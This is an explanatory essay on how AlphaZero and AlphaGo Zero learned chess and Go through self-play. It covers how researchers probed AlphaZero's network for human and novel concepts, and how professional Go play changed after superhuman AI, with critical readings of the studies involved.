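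In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined roughly one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Its computing power was not lower in the same proportion, because each network evaluation takes a lot of computation and the two programs ran on different hardware. But AlphaZero examined far fewer continuations than Stockfish and still played better, which is direct evidence that it had learned to select the ones that mattered.

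### Predicting professionals and beating them

DeepMind also compared human games and self-play more directly by training a second network of AlphaGo Zero's design on the KGS games, with nearly the same loss function. The target for each position was the human's move instead of the search's move probabilities, and z was the result of the human game.

The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training. The weaker player was thus better at predicting expert moves. Training a network to imitate experts rewards it for matching the expert's move, even when that move is a mistake, and penalizes it for choosing a better one.

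The network's first choice matched the professional's move 49% of the time, from a few hundred options, even though it had never seen a human game. Some of these moves were surely obvious, such as saving stones under attack, but the agreement still suggests that much of human precedent was sound. The larger, stronger network from the 40-day run agreed slightly more often, at 51.3%, so play did not move steadily away from human precedent as strength increased.

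The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of the professional games. According to the text, the human-trained network did, but the table lists an error of 0.207 for that network and 0.177 for the self-play network. If the table is right, features the program learned from its own games predicted the winners of human games better than features learned from human games.

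The three-day run produced about 30 times as many games as the KGS collection holds, so the self-play network had more data as well as different data. Its data also kept improving as the player improved, unlike a fixed collection. The experiment shows that self-play overtook training on the available human games, but it doesn't show how well training on an equally large set of expert games would have worked.

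### The order of discovery

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, focusing greedily on capturing stones. By 19 hours it was handling influence, territory and the survival of groups, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several fights at once.

DeepMind also tracked joseki, the standard corner sequences. Five joseki common in professional play appeared during training, although the program had never seen them. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also use, in which a player invades the corner at the point on the third line from each edge. The program later switched to a variation that professionals had not known.

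The program reached the human sequence independently and used it heavily before moving on to the new variation. This order is some evidence that the human sequence is good and that the program found something better. If it had only ever played the new variation, it might have missed the human one. Frequency is an imperfect measure of quality, however. A sequence may also fall out of use because the program's opponent, another copy of itself, has learned to answer it.

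The results in chess were similar. AlphaZero found the 12 most popular human openings during self-play and played each often at some stage. In shogi, it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other.

Ladders are diagonal chases that a distant stone can decide. Human beginners learn them in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only much later in training. *ELF OpenGo* tested its program on 100 ladder positions and found that it still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 trials per move helped but did not eliminate the errors. Facebook AI (2019) notes that people commonly look 30 or more moves ahead when reading ladders.

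A person can do this because a ladder repeats. Once players have seen the pattern, they can look along the diagonal to check whether a stone is in the way. The search, however, has to treat each step as a separate choice. The network also has difficulty because each layer combines a point only with its immediate neighbours. Information takes about 18 layers to cross the board, and the three-day network had 39 in its main body.

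Programs trained by self-play therefore learned features in a different order from the one humans teach, and they learned some of them poorly. They were weak where relevance depends on a distant stone and a long forced sequence, as in ladders. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists ladders among the imperfections of such programs, and reports that they have not solved some notoriously difficult Go problems. A program can be superhuman overall and still miss something that a beginner would notice.

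### Programs that only imitate

A program that only imitates people shows how far precedent can go without any training to win. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on written records of games from the chess site Lichess. Each model saw only games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were not shown the board or given the rules.

The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, but only when the researchers made them choose their most probable move almost every time. A model that instead picks each move as often as the players it learned from would also makes their mistakes as often as they do. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, such a model cannot beat the best of those players.

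Choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote. Suppose 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% are split evenly among six blunders. Picking moves in proportion to their popularity gives the best move 40% of the time, while always picking the most popular move gives it every time. The gains came mostly from a small number of positions where a blunder would have had serious consequences.

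The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data, since a vote among players helps only when they make different mistakes. However, all three models ended up no higher than about 1500, which could also reflect a limit on what models of this size can do without seeing the board.

Either way, playing better than the players one learned from is different from going beyond precedent. The vote removes individual errors, but it favours moves that many players already make. A move that people play one time in 10,000 would always lose the vote, however good it was.

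The contrast is sharper in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which uses one network design both to imitate human players, including amateurs, and to strengthen a superhuman engine. Its MAIA-3 model, trained on human blitz games, uses both players' ratings to predict the move a person played and is correct 57.1% of the time. The same design, trained on engine self-play, added more than 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, and helped it win tournaments against Stockfish. The comparison is loose, because Leela also searches and MAIA-3 is meant to reproduce human errors.

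Go also has models of this kind. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes KataGo HumanSL, which predicts human moves from the position, the players' ranks and the date of the game, which is useful because the way people play changes over time.

Some programs learn by imitating engines instead of people and play without search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, rate the strongest of these at up to human master level and warn against calling them grandmasters. One such program is rated 2895 against people in online blitz but only 2299 in a tournament against engines. These programs play better than most people, but they do so by copying discoveries that another machine made through search or self-play.

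### Self-made precedent

AlphaZero had its own precedent in the 44 million chess games it played in training. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500, so AlphaZero played about 240 lifetimes' worth. When it later played Stockfish, it could use what its network had retained from those games to evaluate unfamiliar positions. Although it had gone beyond human precedent, it had learned what mattered from its own games and not from the rules alone.

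KataGo rated Move 37 a strong candidate even before any search, presumably because similar shoulder hits had often worked well in its own games.

Such a move must have first appeared in training without that support, probably because random noise in the priors led the program to try it. In AlphaGo Zero, noise made up a quarter of each prior in the current position. If a move did well, the next network gave it a higher prior. Human players also build traditions by trying moves and keeping the successful ones, though far more slowly and with teachers who can explain their reasons.

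Learning from its own past play can make a program miss good moves, just as learning from human games can. Miłosz and colleagues started with a Leela network trained to imitate the results of search and gave it further self-play training without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. The original network had ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed, and the further training could raise such moves to first place. But the training recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

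This happens because, in this kind of training, the program learns only from moves it plays. If a good move becomes too rare, the program stops seeing its results and has no evidence that would lead it to play the move more often. Miłosz and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising the network for abandoning moves it had once rated as promising, but they note that this cannot lead it to strong moves it had never considered. AlphaZero's search and random noise make the program more likely to try neglected moves, but they don't guarantee that it will try every good move often enough to learn its value.

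## What AlphaZero attends to in chess, and whether grandmasters can learn it

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and its own games, so strong players could compare its play with what they had taught for generations. They began by looking for recurring themes in its games. Researchers then searched its neural network, at first for concepts people already had and later for ones they might lack.

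### How strong players read its games

*Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) is the fullest account of these themes. Sadler, a grandmaster, and Regan, a Women's International Master, studied thousands of games with DeepMind's help. They find that much of AlphaZero's play matches what human players have worked out over the past 200 years. In their account, AlphaZero stands out most for how active its pieces are and how much it restricts the opponent's, especially the king.

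One of their themes is the advance of the rook's pawn, which starts in front of a rook at the edge of the board. AlphaZero often pushes this pawn until it is close to the opponent's king. This requires several moves and may threaten nothing at first. But the pawn takes away a square the king might need, and it can still be there 20 moves later when an attack begins.

AlphaZero also makes long-term sacrifices, giving up material to gain time or space or to damage the opponent's position, and it may recover the material only much later. In the sacrifices that most players learn first, the attacker wins the material back or forces checkmate within a few moves. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), David Silver describes a game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth, while Stockfish's evaluation showed Stockfish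 well ahead.

Keene (2019), in *Game changer*, reviews the book and prints one of the games against Stockfish. AlphaZero is a pawn down after eight moves and castles, and by move 15 its queen has crossed to the side where Black's king stands. Keene marks Black's 15th move as the first new one, so human players had already sacrificed the pawn and reached the same position.

Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue's opponent in 1997, writes in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (2018) that AlphaZero put piece activity ahead of material and chose positions that looked risky to him. People had expected machines to approach perfection through dry manoeuvring and endless draws. He argues that most programs reflect the priorities and prejudices of their programmers, but AlphaZero programs itself, so "its style reflects the truth". He also admits that he was pleased to see a style like his own.

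This way of reading has weaknesses. The famous games are a selection, since AlphaZero drew 839 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish and DeepMind released 20 that Sadler had picked as the best. Showing that AlphaZero advances its rook's pawn unusually often would require counting how often humans do so in similar positions. A sacrifice also looks stronger when the opponent misjudges it, as Stockfish did in the game with the four pawns. And readers describe the games in familiar terms such as activity, space and king safety, which a grandmaster will find in almost any successful attack, whether or not they match anything in the program's evaluation.

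### Human concepts inside the network

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* tests whether they match. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, co-wrote it with researchers mostly from DeepMind and Google.

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Nobody assigned these numbers a meaning. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers picked a concept they could already calculate, such as Stockfish's king safety score, and chose the weights so that the probe's total came as close as possible to that score. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, left the network unchanged, and tested the probe on positions not used for fitting. If the probe predicts the score well, the layer contains that information in an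 easily readable form.

They did this for more than 100 concepts, at every layer and at many points in training. They also tried to predict the concepts from the raw board and from the untrained network. Both attempts mostly did badly, so the success later in training came from what the network had learned.

Many human chess concepts could be detected in AlphaZero's network. For many of them, detection accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. Across the network's 20 main blocks, accuracy usually stopped rising around the tenth.

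A probe shows only that information is present, so the researchers tested which concepts mattered for AlphaZero's judgement by trying to reproduce its value estimates from the concepts alone. When they used only the difference in the number of each piece, the best-fitting weights settled close to the conventional piece values after 128,000 training steps. With a wider set of concepts, material and space had a measurable influence after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to influence the estimates only after 8,000 steps, and their influence grew substantially from 32,000 onward. Doggers, in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, notes that the weight on material then levelled off and fell as mobility and king safety gained weight.

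Kramnik came to a similar conclusion before he saw any of these results. He studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of a single training run. In his view, the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it could evaluate material. The next version was better at king safety, and the one after that could predict which attacks would succeed.

Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero "seems to place less value" on material, yet across ordinary positions its estimates imply roughly the piece values that beginners learn. Both findings can be true, because the fitted values are averages and don't show how readily AlphaZero makes exceptions. Some direct evidence also supports the players' impression that AlphaZero gives material less weight, since Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

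AlphaZero arrived at piece values, mobility and king safety on its own, as it did at the popular human openings. These concepts are therefore unlikely to be just habits that players passed on to each other. AlphaZero departs from human precedent in some ways, but it agrees with much of it.

### What the probes leave out

Some of the information a probe finds may play no part in the program's decisions. For example, Stockfish's imbalance score compares the two sides' combinations of pieces. Probes can read this score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the end of the network's main body, and it has almost no effect on AlphaZero's value estimate.

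Some of AlphaZero's disagreements with Stockfish come from how the two programs divide work between search and evaluation, not from new ideas. The researchers looked at the positions where a probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 of those where the probe was more favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish leaves such captures to its search, so its evaluation can ignore them. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network needs to anticipate the capture.

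The larger gap is that a probe can find only what a researcher has already defined. Most of what the researchers found in the later layers by other methods remained unexplained. Kramnik told Doggers that some patterns meaningful to AlphaZero make little sense to humans, and he suspected people might be missing something important.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a related pattern in another strong chess network. Its early layers encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to 50–65% in deeper layers. The researchers describe the deeper layers as drifting toward alien representations. The drop could also have another explanation: once the network has used a concept such as king safety to choose a move, it may no longer need to represent that concept separately.

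AlphaZero's openings also show why one trained network is a doubtful guide to the truth about chess, even when it gives one move a high prior. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's two main replies at move 3 are a pawn move to a6 and a knight move that begins the Berlin defence. For many years players thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it, and many now consider the two equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random settings. Two of the resulting networks gave the Berlin a prior of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move a prior nearly as high.

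Kasparov's argument therefore needs qualifying, because some of AlphaZero's preferences depend on chance, even though they are free of its programmers' prejudices about chess. Its preference for activity may well be more stable than its choice between two equal openings, but the opening comparison cannot confirm that.

AlphaZero also arrived at those preferences differently from humans. Between 1400 and 1800, recorded players nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and only later tried other first moves. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Its priors still ended up more varied than top-level human play at the end of the twentieth century, with a spread equivalent to about seven equally likely moves, compared with fewer than four. The comparison is uneven because the human record contains mainly expert games, while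 AlphaZero's includes its time as a beginner.

### Extracting concepts that nobody has named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing superfluous. Each concept, like a probe, is a list of weights on the activations of one layer. Unlike a probe's weights, these can't be found by fitting a known score, because no such score exists for an unknown concept.

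They solved this by using AlphaZero's search. For a given position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and a line that it rated clearly worse. They then looked for weights that give the preferred line at least as high a total as the rejected one at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here v is the list of weights, z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the corresponding list for the rejected line. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Making it as small as possible drives most weights to zero, which removes the superfluous parts. As printed, the conditions would be satisfied by a list of zeros, so in practice the calculation must also require some minimum difference between the two lines'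 weighted sums.

Suppose a layer had only two activations and the minimum difference was 1. After one move, the activations are 3 and 1 in the preferred line and 2 and 4 in the rejected line. After two moves, they are 4 and 5 in the preferred line and 3 and 2 in the rejected line. The first activation is higher by one in the preferred line both times, while the second is lower by three and then higher by three. The smallest weights that work are 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. The real layers have up to 16,384 activations, but a computer can still solve the problem reliably because it is convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is also the best overall.

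Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality, so that the preferred line scores lower. They also compare the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off a move or two later, which makes it harder for weights to satisfy the inequalities by accident.

The positions came from AlphaZero's own games. To find difficult ideas, the researchers used two versions of the program 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions where the two versions' networks preferred different moves.

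### Filtering for usefulness and novelty

This procedure yields many lists of weights, but a lot of them capture something familiar or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues discarded most of the lists in two stages.

The teachability filter tests whether another program can learn the concept. The researchers collected positions whose preferred lines satisfy the same inequalities, and called them prototypes. The student was an earlier training checkpoint of AlphaZero that could play chess but agreed with the finished network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

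For comparison, other students were trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less. The students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, where knowing the concept should not have helped them. They may therefore have learned something about chess in general from the prototypes, as well as the particular concept.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. The researchers fed positions from both through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions that the activations covered, a rough measure of how many different features a layer represents. In one late layer, human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept's weights from a limited number of directions from the human games, and again from the same number from AlphaZero's.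 A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions tried. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original concepts.

"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. The filter uses AlphaZero's own network, which learned from positions like those in AlphaZero's games and may therefore represent them in more detail than positions from human games. A plan can also be missing from grandmaster games because players considered it and thought it was bad. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may closely resemble old ones, and they use the measurement to avoid arguing over descriptions.

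### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

Chess players name each square by a letter, a to h from White's left, and a number, 1 to 8 from White's side. In one of the puzzles, White has a bishop to bring out on move 9. The grandmaster who tried it put the bishop on e3, which follows the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre, while AlphaZero puts it on g5.

Black can chase the bishop away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, again with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

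What happens at move 13 depends on Black's pawn being on h6. Black castles, White's knight captures on d4, a black pawn takes the knight, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a line for a black bishop to capture the queen. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop. White has exchanged a queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and goes on developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were on h7, White would be lost.

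Provoking a pawn move and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but here the sacrifice is sound only after the pawn move has been provoked. Whether the pawn stands on h6 or h7 matters only to a player who will consider giving up the queen, so someone who judges the two ideas separately will reject both.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays White with its king on b1. It makes a queen move to prepare to sacrifice a pawn on b4, close to its own king, to open the position. The grandmaster found the queen move useful but called the pawn push "not natural". Schut and colleagues think the concept is about using short-term threats to achieve long-term or preventive aims, but concede that the link between the two puzzles is not obvious.

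### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants, whom Schut and colleagues do not name, had all held a world championship title. Each received puzzles for three or four unlabeled concepts. In the first phase they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases.

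| Grandmaster | First phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the earlier preprint, gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The published table gives 7 of 15 but still lists a gain of six percentage points, which fits the preprint's figure. The total of 36 to 48 puzzles per grandmaster apparently counts the first batch twice, because it was shown again in the second phase. Each percentage is based on only 12 to 16 puzzles.

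Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept behind the bishop and queen puzzle, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four. The preprint also presents a concept that was too hard to learn from the examples. One of its solutions begins with a pawn move to g4 at move 33, and another begins with a pawn move to a4, on the opposite side of the board, at move 18. Each concept had only four test puzzles, though, so failure to improve on one is weak evidence that people cannot learn it.

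Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error estimates how much an average would vary by chance, so a gain seven times as large would be overwhelming evidence of improvement. But the published results imply a larger standard error. Scores rose in eight cases, fell in two and stayed the same in three, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, which gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is less than three times that, so it is probably not luck, but the evidence is far from overwhelming. Luck could easily shift a single player's score by two puzzles, so it could account for the fourth grandmaster's gain of one.

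Even if the improvement is real, it could have several causes. The study had no control group, such as grandmasters who spent the same time on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers had made this comparison when the student was a program. General practice could therefore explain part of the gain. The players could also have learned in the second phase that the natural move in these puzzles is usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. They reply that players at this level already do so routinely, which is plausible but does not replace a control group.

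An answer counted as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero's, so a grandmaster who found a different but equally good move got no credit. The four training runs that split over the Berlin defence show that AlphaZero's network can strongly prefer one of two nearly equal moves. This is less of a problem for the puzzles, because their solutions came from the full search and the researchers left out lines with similar evaluations. Still, the researchers could have used a separate engine to check how much worse the grandmasters' own moves were.

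Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, so outsiders can examine them. Outsiders cannot repeat the extraction, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The grandmasters' individual answers are also private.

### Different expectations about what is relevant

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero and human players have different priors over concepts. "Priors" here means expectations about which concepts apply in a position, how important they are and how they can be combined, which is a looser sense than a policy network's move probabilities. Human players learn to associate certain features with certain kinds of position. AlphaZero formed its own associations, and the researchers think this makes its play more flexible. For example, it puts less emphasis on material and switches more easily between the two sides of the board.

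In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks already point at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side, a slow plan that gives Black time to respond. Schut and colleagues report that no other plan keeps White's advantage. A player would easily understand the queen move, but the exposed king makes the rest of the board seem unimportant.

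This explanation is the authors' conjecture, and they did not measure anyone's expectations. They could have asked the grandmasters before each puzzle which features of the position seemed important, and compared the answers before and after teaching.

They also point to a difference in objectives. AlphaZero is trained to play as well as possible, while a human player is trying to beat a particular person. If that opponent is weaker, short of time or tired, the player may reasonably choose a slightly worse move that is harder to answer. This could explain some of the gap in tournament games, but it explains less in a puzzle, where the grandmaster has no opponent to exploit, unless the habit carries over.

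Schut and colleagues also mention time and computing power. Silver and colleagues estimate that a human grandmaster examines hundreds of possibilities per decision and AlphaZero tens of thousands. A player who can check so few has good reason to dismiss most queen sacrifices without calculation, since nearly all of them lose. Even when a sacrifice is sound, the player must follow it up accurately for many moves with less material. Caution about material may therefore be a sensible rule for people that AlphaZero doesn't need.

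The teaching results offer some evidence on this, though the study was small. After seeing a dozen examples, the grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves without having gained any computing power. At least part of the gap therefore seems to come from what they considered. This holds even if priming caused the whole improvement, because a player who starts to take strange moves seriously is considering different moves. But in that case, the grandmasters would have learned to distrust their first choice in general, rather than learning the particular concepts that the researchers extracted.

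## Records of human play after the machines

The four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves for an experiment. Professional Go players had a stronger reason to study AlphaGo's, because a player who ignored a better move could lose tournament games to opponents who had learned it. Their games since 2016 are a public record of which machine ideas they adopted and whether their play improved.

### Two corner sequences

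Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe two early changes. DeepMind published the article shortly before AlphaGo's match with Ke Jie.

The 3-3 invasion starts when one player has a stone near a corner, usually on the fourth line from both edges, and the opponent plays on the third line from both edges. The invader takes the corner, and the defender gets a wall facing the rest of the board. Players knew this sequence well, but teachers considered it unsuitable for the opening, when the board is almost empty and a wall is worth the most.

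The textbook version includes four moves low on the side. The invader pushes along the second line under the wall, the defender blocks, the invader connects, and the defender protects a cutting point. These moves make the corner safe but also strengthen the defender's wall. AlphaGo left them out. Its corner was slightly less secure, but it could still escape along the other side or finish the sequence later, and its opponent gained only moderate influence. By April 2017 at least one professional had tried leaving out the four moves in an official game, though Baker and Fan do not name the player.

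The Magic Sword is a complicated family of joseki that usually ends with one player holding the corner and the other the side. AlphaGo had learned modern joseki from human games and mostly followed them, but here it often let the opponent shut it in and took territory as compensation. Most players would have rejected this because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. AlphaGo then played a stone near the wall, so the opponent had to strengthen the wall or risk having it attacked. Kim Jiseok, a top South Korean professional, soon played the line in a tournament game and won. He is the earliest adopter Baker and Fan name, though they do not say he was the first.

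AlphaGo seemed to value territory more than people did in these cases, but it favored influence in others. At move 37 it gave up territory for influence, and Baker and Fan show another game in which it had three corners' less territory than its opponent and relied on influence across the whole board. In a third game it played six stones along the second line to keep the opponent's stones separated. This gained only four points of territory, and according to a Go saying, playing on that line brings "only defeat". AlphaGo later reduced the influence these moves had given the opponent.

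The program evaluated each wall by what else was on the board, so no new maxim about territory and influence replaces the old one. Players can copy a corner sequence in an afternoon, but learning when to use it is much harder.

These examples are also limited evidence, because DeepMind selected them to advertise its program and a single win by Kim is weak evidence of the quality of one opening sequence. Determining whether professionals improved requires a much larger sample.

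### Measuring 71 years of professional moves

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, so the moves come from nearly 100,000 games.

For every position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The Decision Quality Index, which measures the quality of the human's move, is 100% minus the difference. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the human's gives 49%, the human's move scores 97%.

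The Novelty Index is based on the first move in each game that produces a sequence missing from all earlier games in the collection. The index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game whose first novel move is move 10 scores 50. More than half of these novel moves come before move 10, and about 99% of games have had one by move 21. A novel move need not contain a new idea. It may be a blunder, or an ordinary move that nobody had played after those particular earlier moves.

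The quality of human play changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty also rose sharply after 2016, even though the growing record of games tends to lower it by making new games follow earlier ones for more moves.

Shin and colleagues were surprised by how little the quality of play had improved before 2016, but their method could hide some of the earlier progress. It separates the effect of each year from the effect of each player, so the yearly trend reflects how the same people's play changed over time. If every generation started out stronger than the last but nobody improved during a career, the trend would be flat even though professional play was getting better. This also makes the rise after 2016 more convincing, because it reflects existing professionals playing better rather than strong young newcomers replacing older players.

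### How large the improvement was

Shin and colleagues also estimated how the quality of novel moves changed compared with other moves. The figures below are percentage points of winning chance, measured against ordinary moves played before superhuman AI.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

Novel moves improved by 0.515 points more than other moves did after AI (the interaction between novelty and the post-AI period). Before 2016, the move that departed from recorded games was on average clearly worse than other moves, as one would expect if precedent was mostly sound. Afterwards, it was almost as good as the rest, and professionals were departing from precedent sooner.

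This result is not enough to show that novelty caused the improvement, though the paper's title suggests it did. Each game has only one novel move. If a game contributes 60 moves, the novel one accounts for about 3% of the total gain in quality, even though novel moves improved nearly twice as much as ordinary ones. Novelty could have helped indirectly by leading to positions that players handle better, but the calculation does not test this. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI raised quality by increasing novelty.

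A gain of 0.6 points is hard to notice in a single move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, and 30 such gains add up to 18 points. On this rough sum, a player from after 2016 who faced an otherwise equal player from before would have about a 68% chance of winning at move 60, instead of 50%. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with AI, reads the same data differently in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* and thinks they suggest that AI has had minimal impact on human performance.

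However, KataGo estimates that chance by assuming that strong programs will finish the game. Human players make many larger mistakes over the next hundred moves, so an early lead of this size will often disappear. Even a real improvement may therefore decide few games between people.

### Copying or understanding

Players could have produced both trends by memorising what a program plays. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways, and in each case the improvement remained:

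- They excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% also improved after 2016.
- They looked at moves 21 to 60, where almost every position on the whole board is new to the players. Quality rose for moves 21 to 50.
- They looked only at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, so that a memorised line would no longer apply. These replies improved as well.
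- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before superhuman AI, so that copies of those moves would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These results make it unlikely that professionals simply recited whole games, but they are weaker evidence against copying individual moves or sequences. A move that differs from KataGo's choice may still be one the player learned from another program or from KataGo's list of alternatives. A position can also be new as a whole even though one corner is familiar. If a player uses a memorised 30-move corner sequence starting at move 25, the analysis would count those moves as unmemorised because the stones elsewhere are different.

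The added machine games are also a small sample. The 600,000 moves make about 10,000 games at 60 moves each, and professionals have studied far more than that.

In *go lives*, Lantz interviews the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who says people expected to copy the machines' new patterns but actually learned that a player can break off any pattern at any moment if another part of the board matters more. AlphaGo's 3-3 invasion is an example, because its novelty lies in the moves AlphaGo left out. A player who understands this can leave a sequence unfinished in positions that no program has shown them, which memorisation alone would not allow. This would help explain why moves that differ from KataGo's also improved, although Shin and colleagues did not test for it.

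### The judge, the missing control group and the tools

The study measures move quality only with KataGo, and many professionals now train with KataGo or similar programs. If KataGo rates one of two equally good moves slightly higher, players who train with it will probably choose that move more often and score better as a result. The average gain is only 0.6 points, so even a small bias could account for part of it. Excluding exact matches does not remove the problem, because KataGo may also overrate these players' other moves. Scoring the same games with a program built on a different method would be a useful check.

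The results of professional games cannot replace such a judge. Every game has one winner and one loser, so if all professionals improve equally, their average results stay the same.

The study also lacks a control group, because all professionals could follow AlphaGo's games. The evidence that AI caused the change therefore comes mainly from its timing, which is persuasive because quality rose suddenly after decades of little change. Shin and colleagues add that other research groups have confirmed the increase.

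But training tools arrived at almost the same time as the new ideas. TuesdayBornWhale notes that open-source programs able to beat any human have been available since 2017, along with software that lets players explore their own games. Such a tool can help players improve without adopting any of the machines' ideas, because it shows them their mistakes the same day. Earlier programs reported only the chance of winning. Morse says that KataGo became more useful for study because it estimates the score in points, which is how people judge a game.

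Both routes involve a machine that can distinguish good moves from bad ones, but they differ in where the new moves come from. If the program mainly grades moves, people may have thought of many of the novel ones themselves and used the machine to find out which worked.

Chess could help separate the influence of AlphaZero's games from that of computer training in general, because professionals had trained with superhuman engines for years before those games appeared. If players began to push the rook's pawn toward the enemy king more often after they saw the games, the arrival of computer training would be a poor explanation for the change.

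### More varied openings or more alike

Reports from 2026 suggest that professional openings have become less varied, despite the rise in novelty. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* summarises a February feature in MIT Technology Review, which reported that professionals train every day by replicating a program's moves instead of developing their own style. AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves* draws on the same feature and adds that opening sequences have converged across the profession.

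Both can be true, because the Novelty Index does not measure variety. Suppose professionals divide their games evenly among ten old openings and then all switch to a single new one. The first games after the switch differ from all earlier recorded games almost immediately, so novelty rises sharply, while variety falls from ten openings to one. As more games with the new opening are recorded, novelty should fall again. Shin and colleagues' data end in 2021, which may be too early to show this.

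The reports of convergence come from journalism about how players work. A direct test would measure how evenly each year's professional games are spread across openings, and whether a few sequences now make up a larger share than in 2015.

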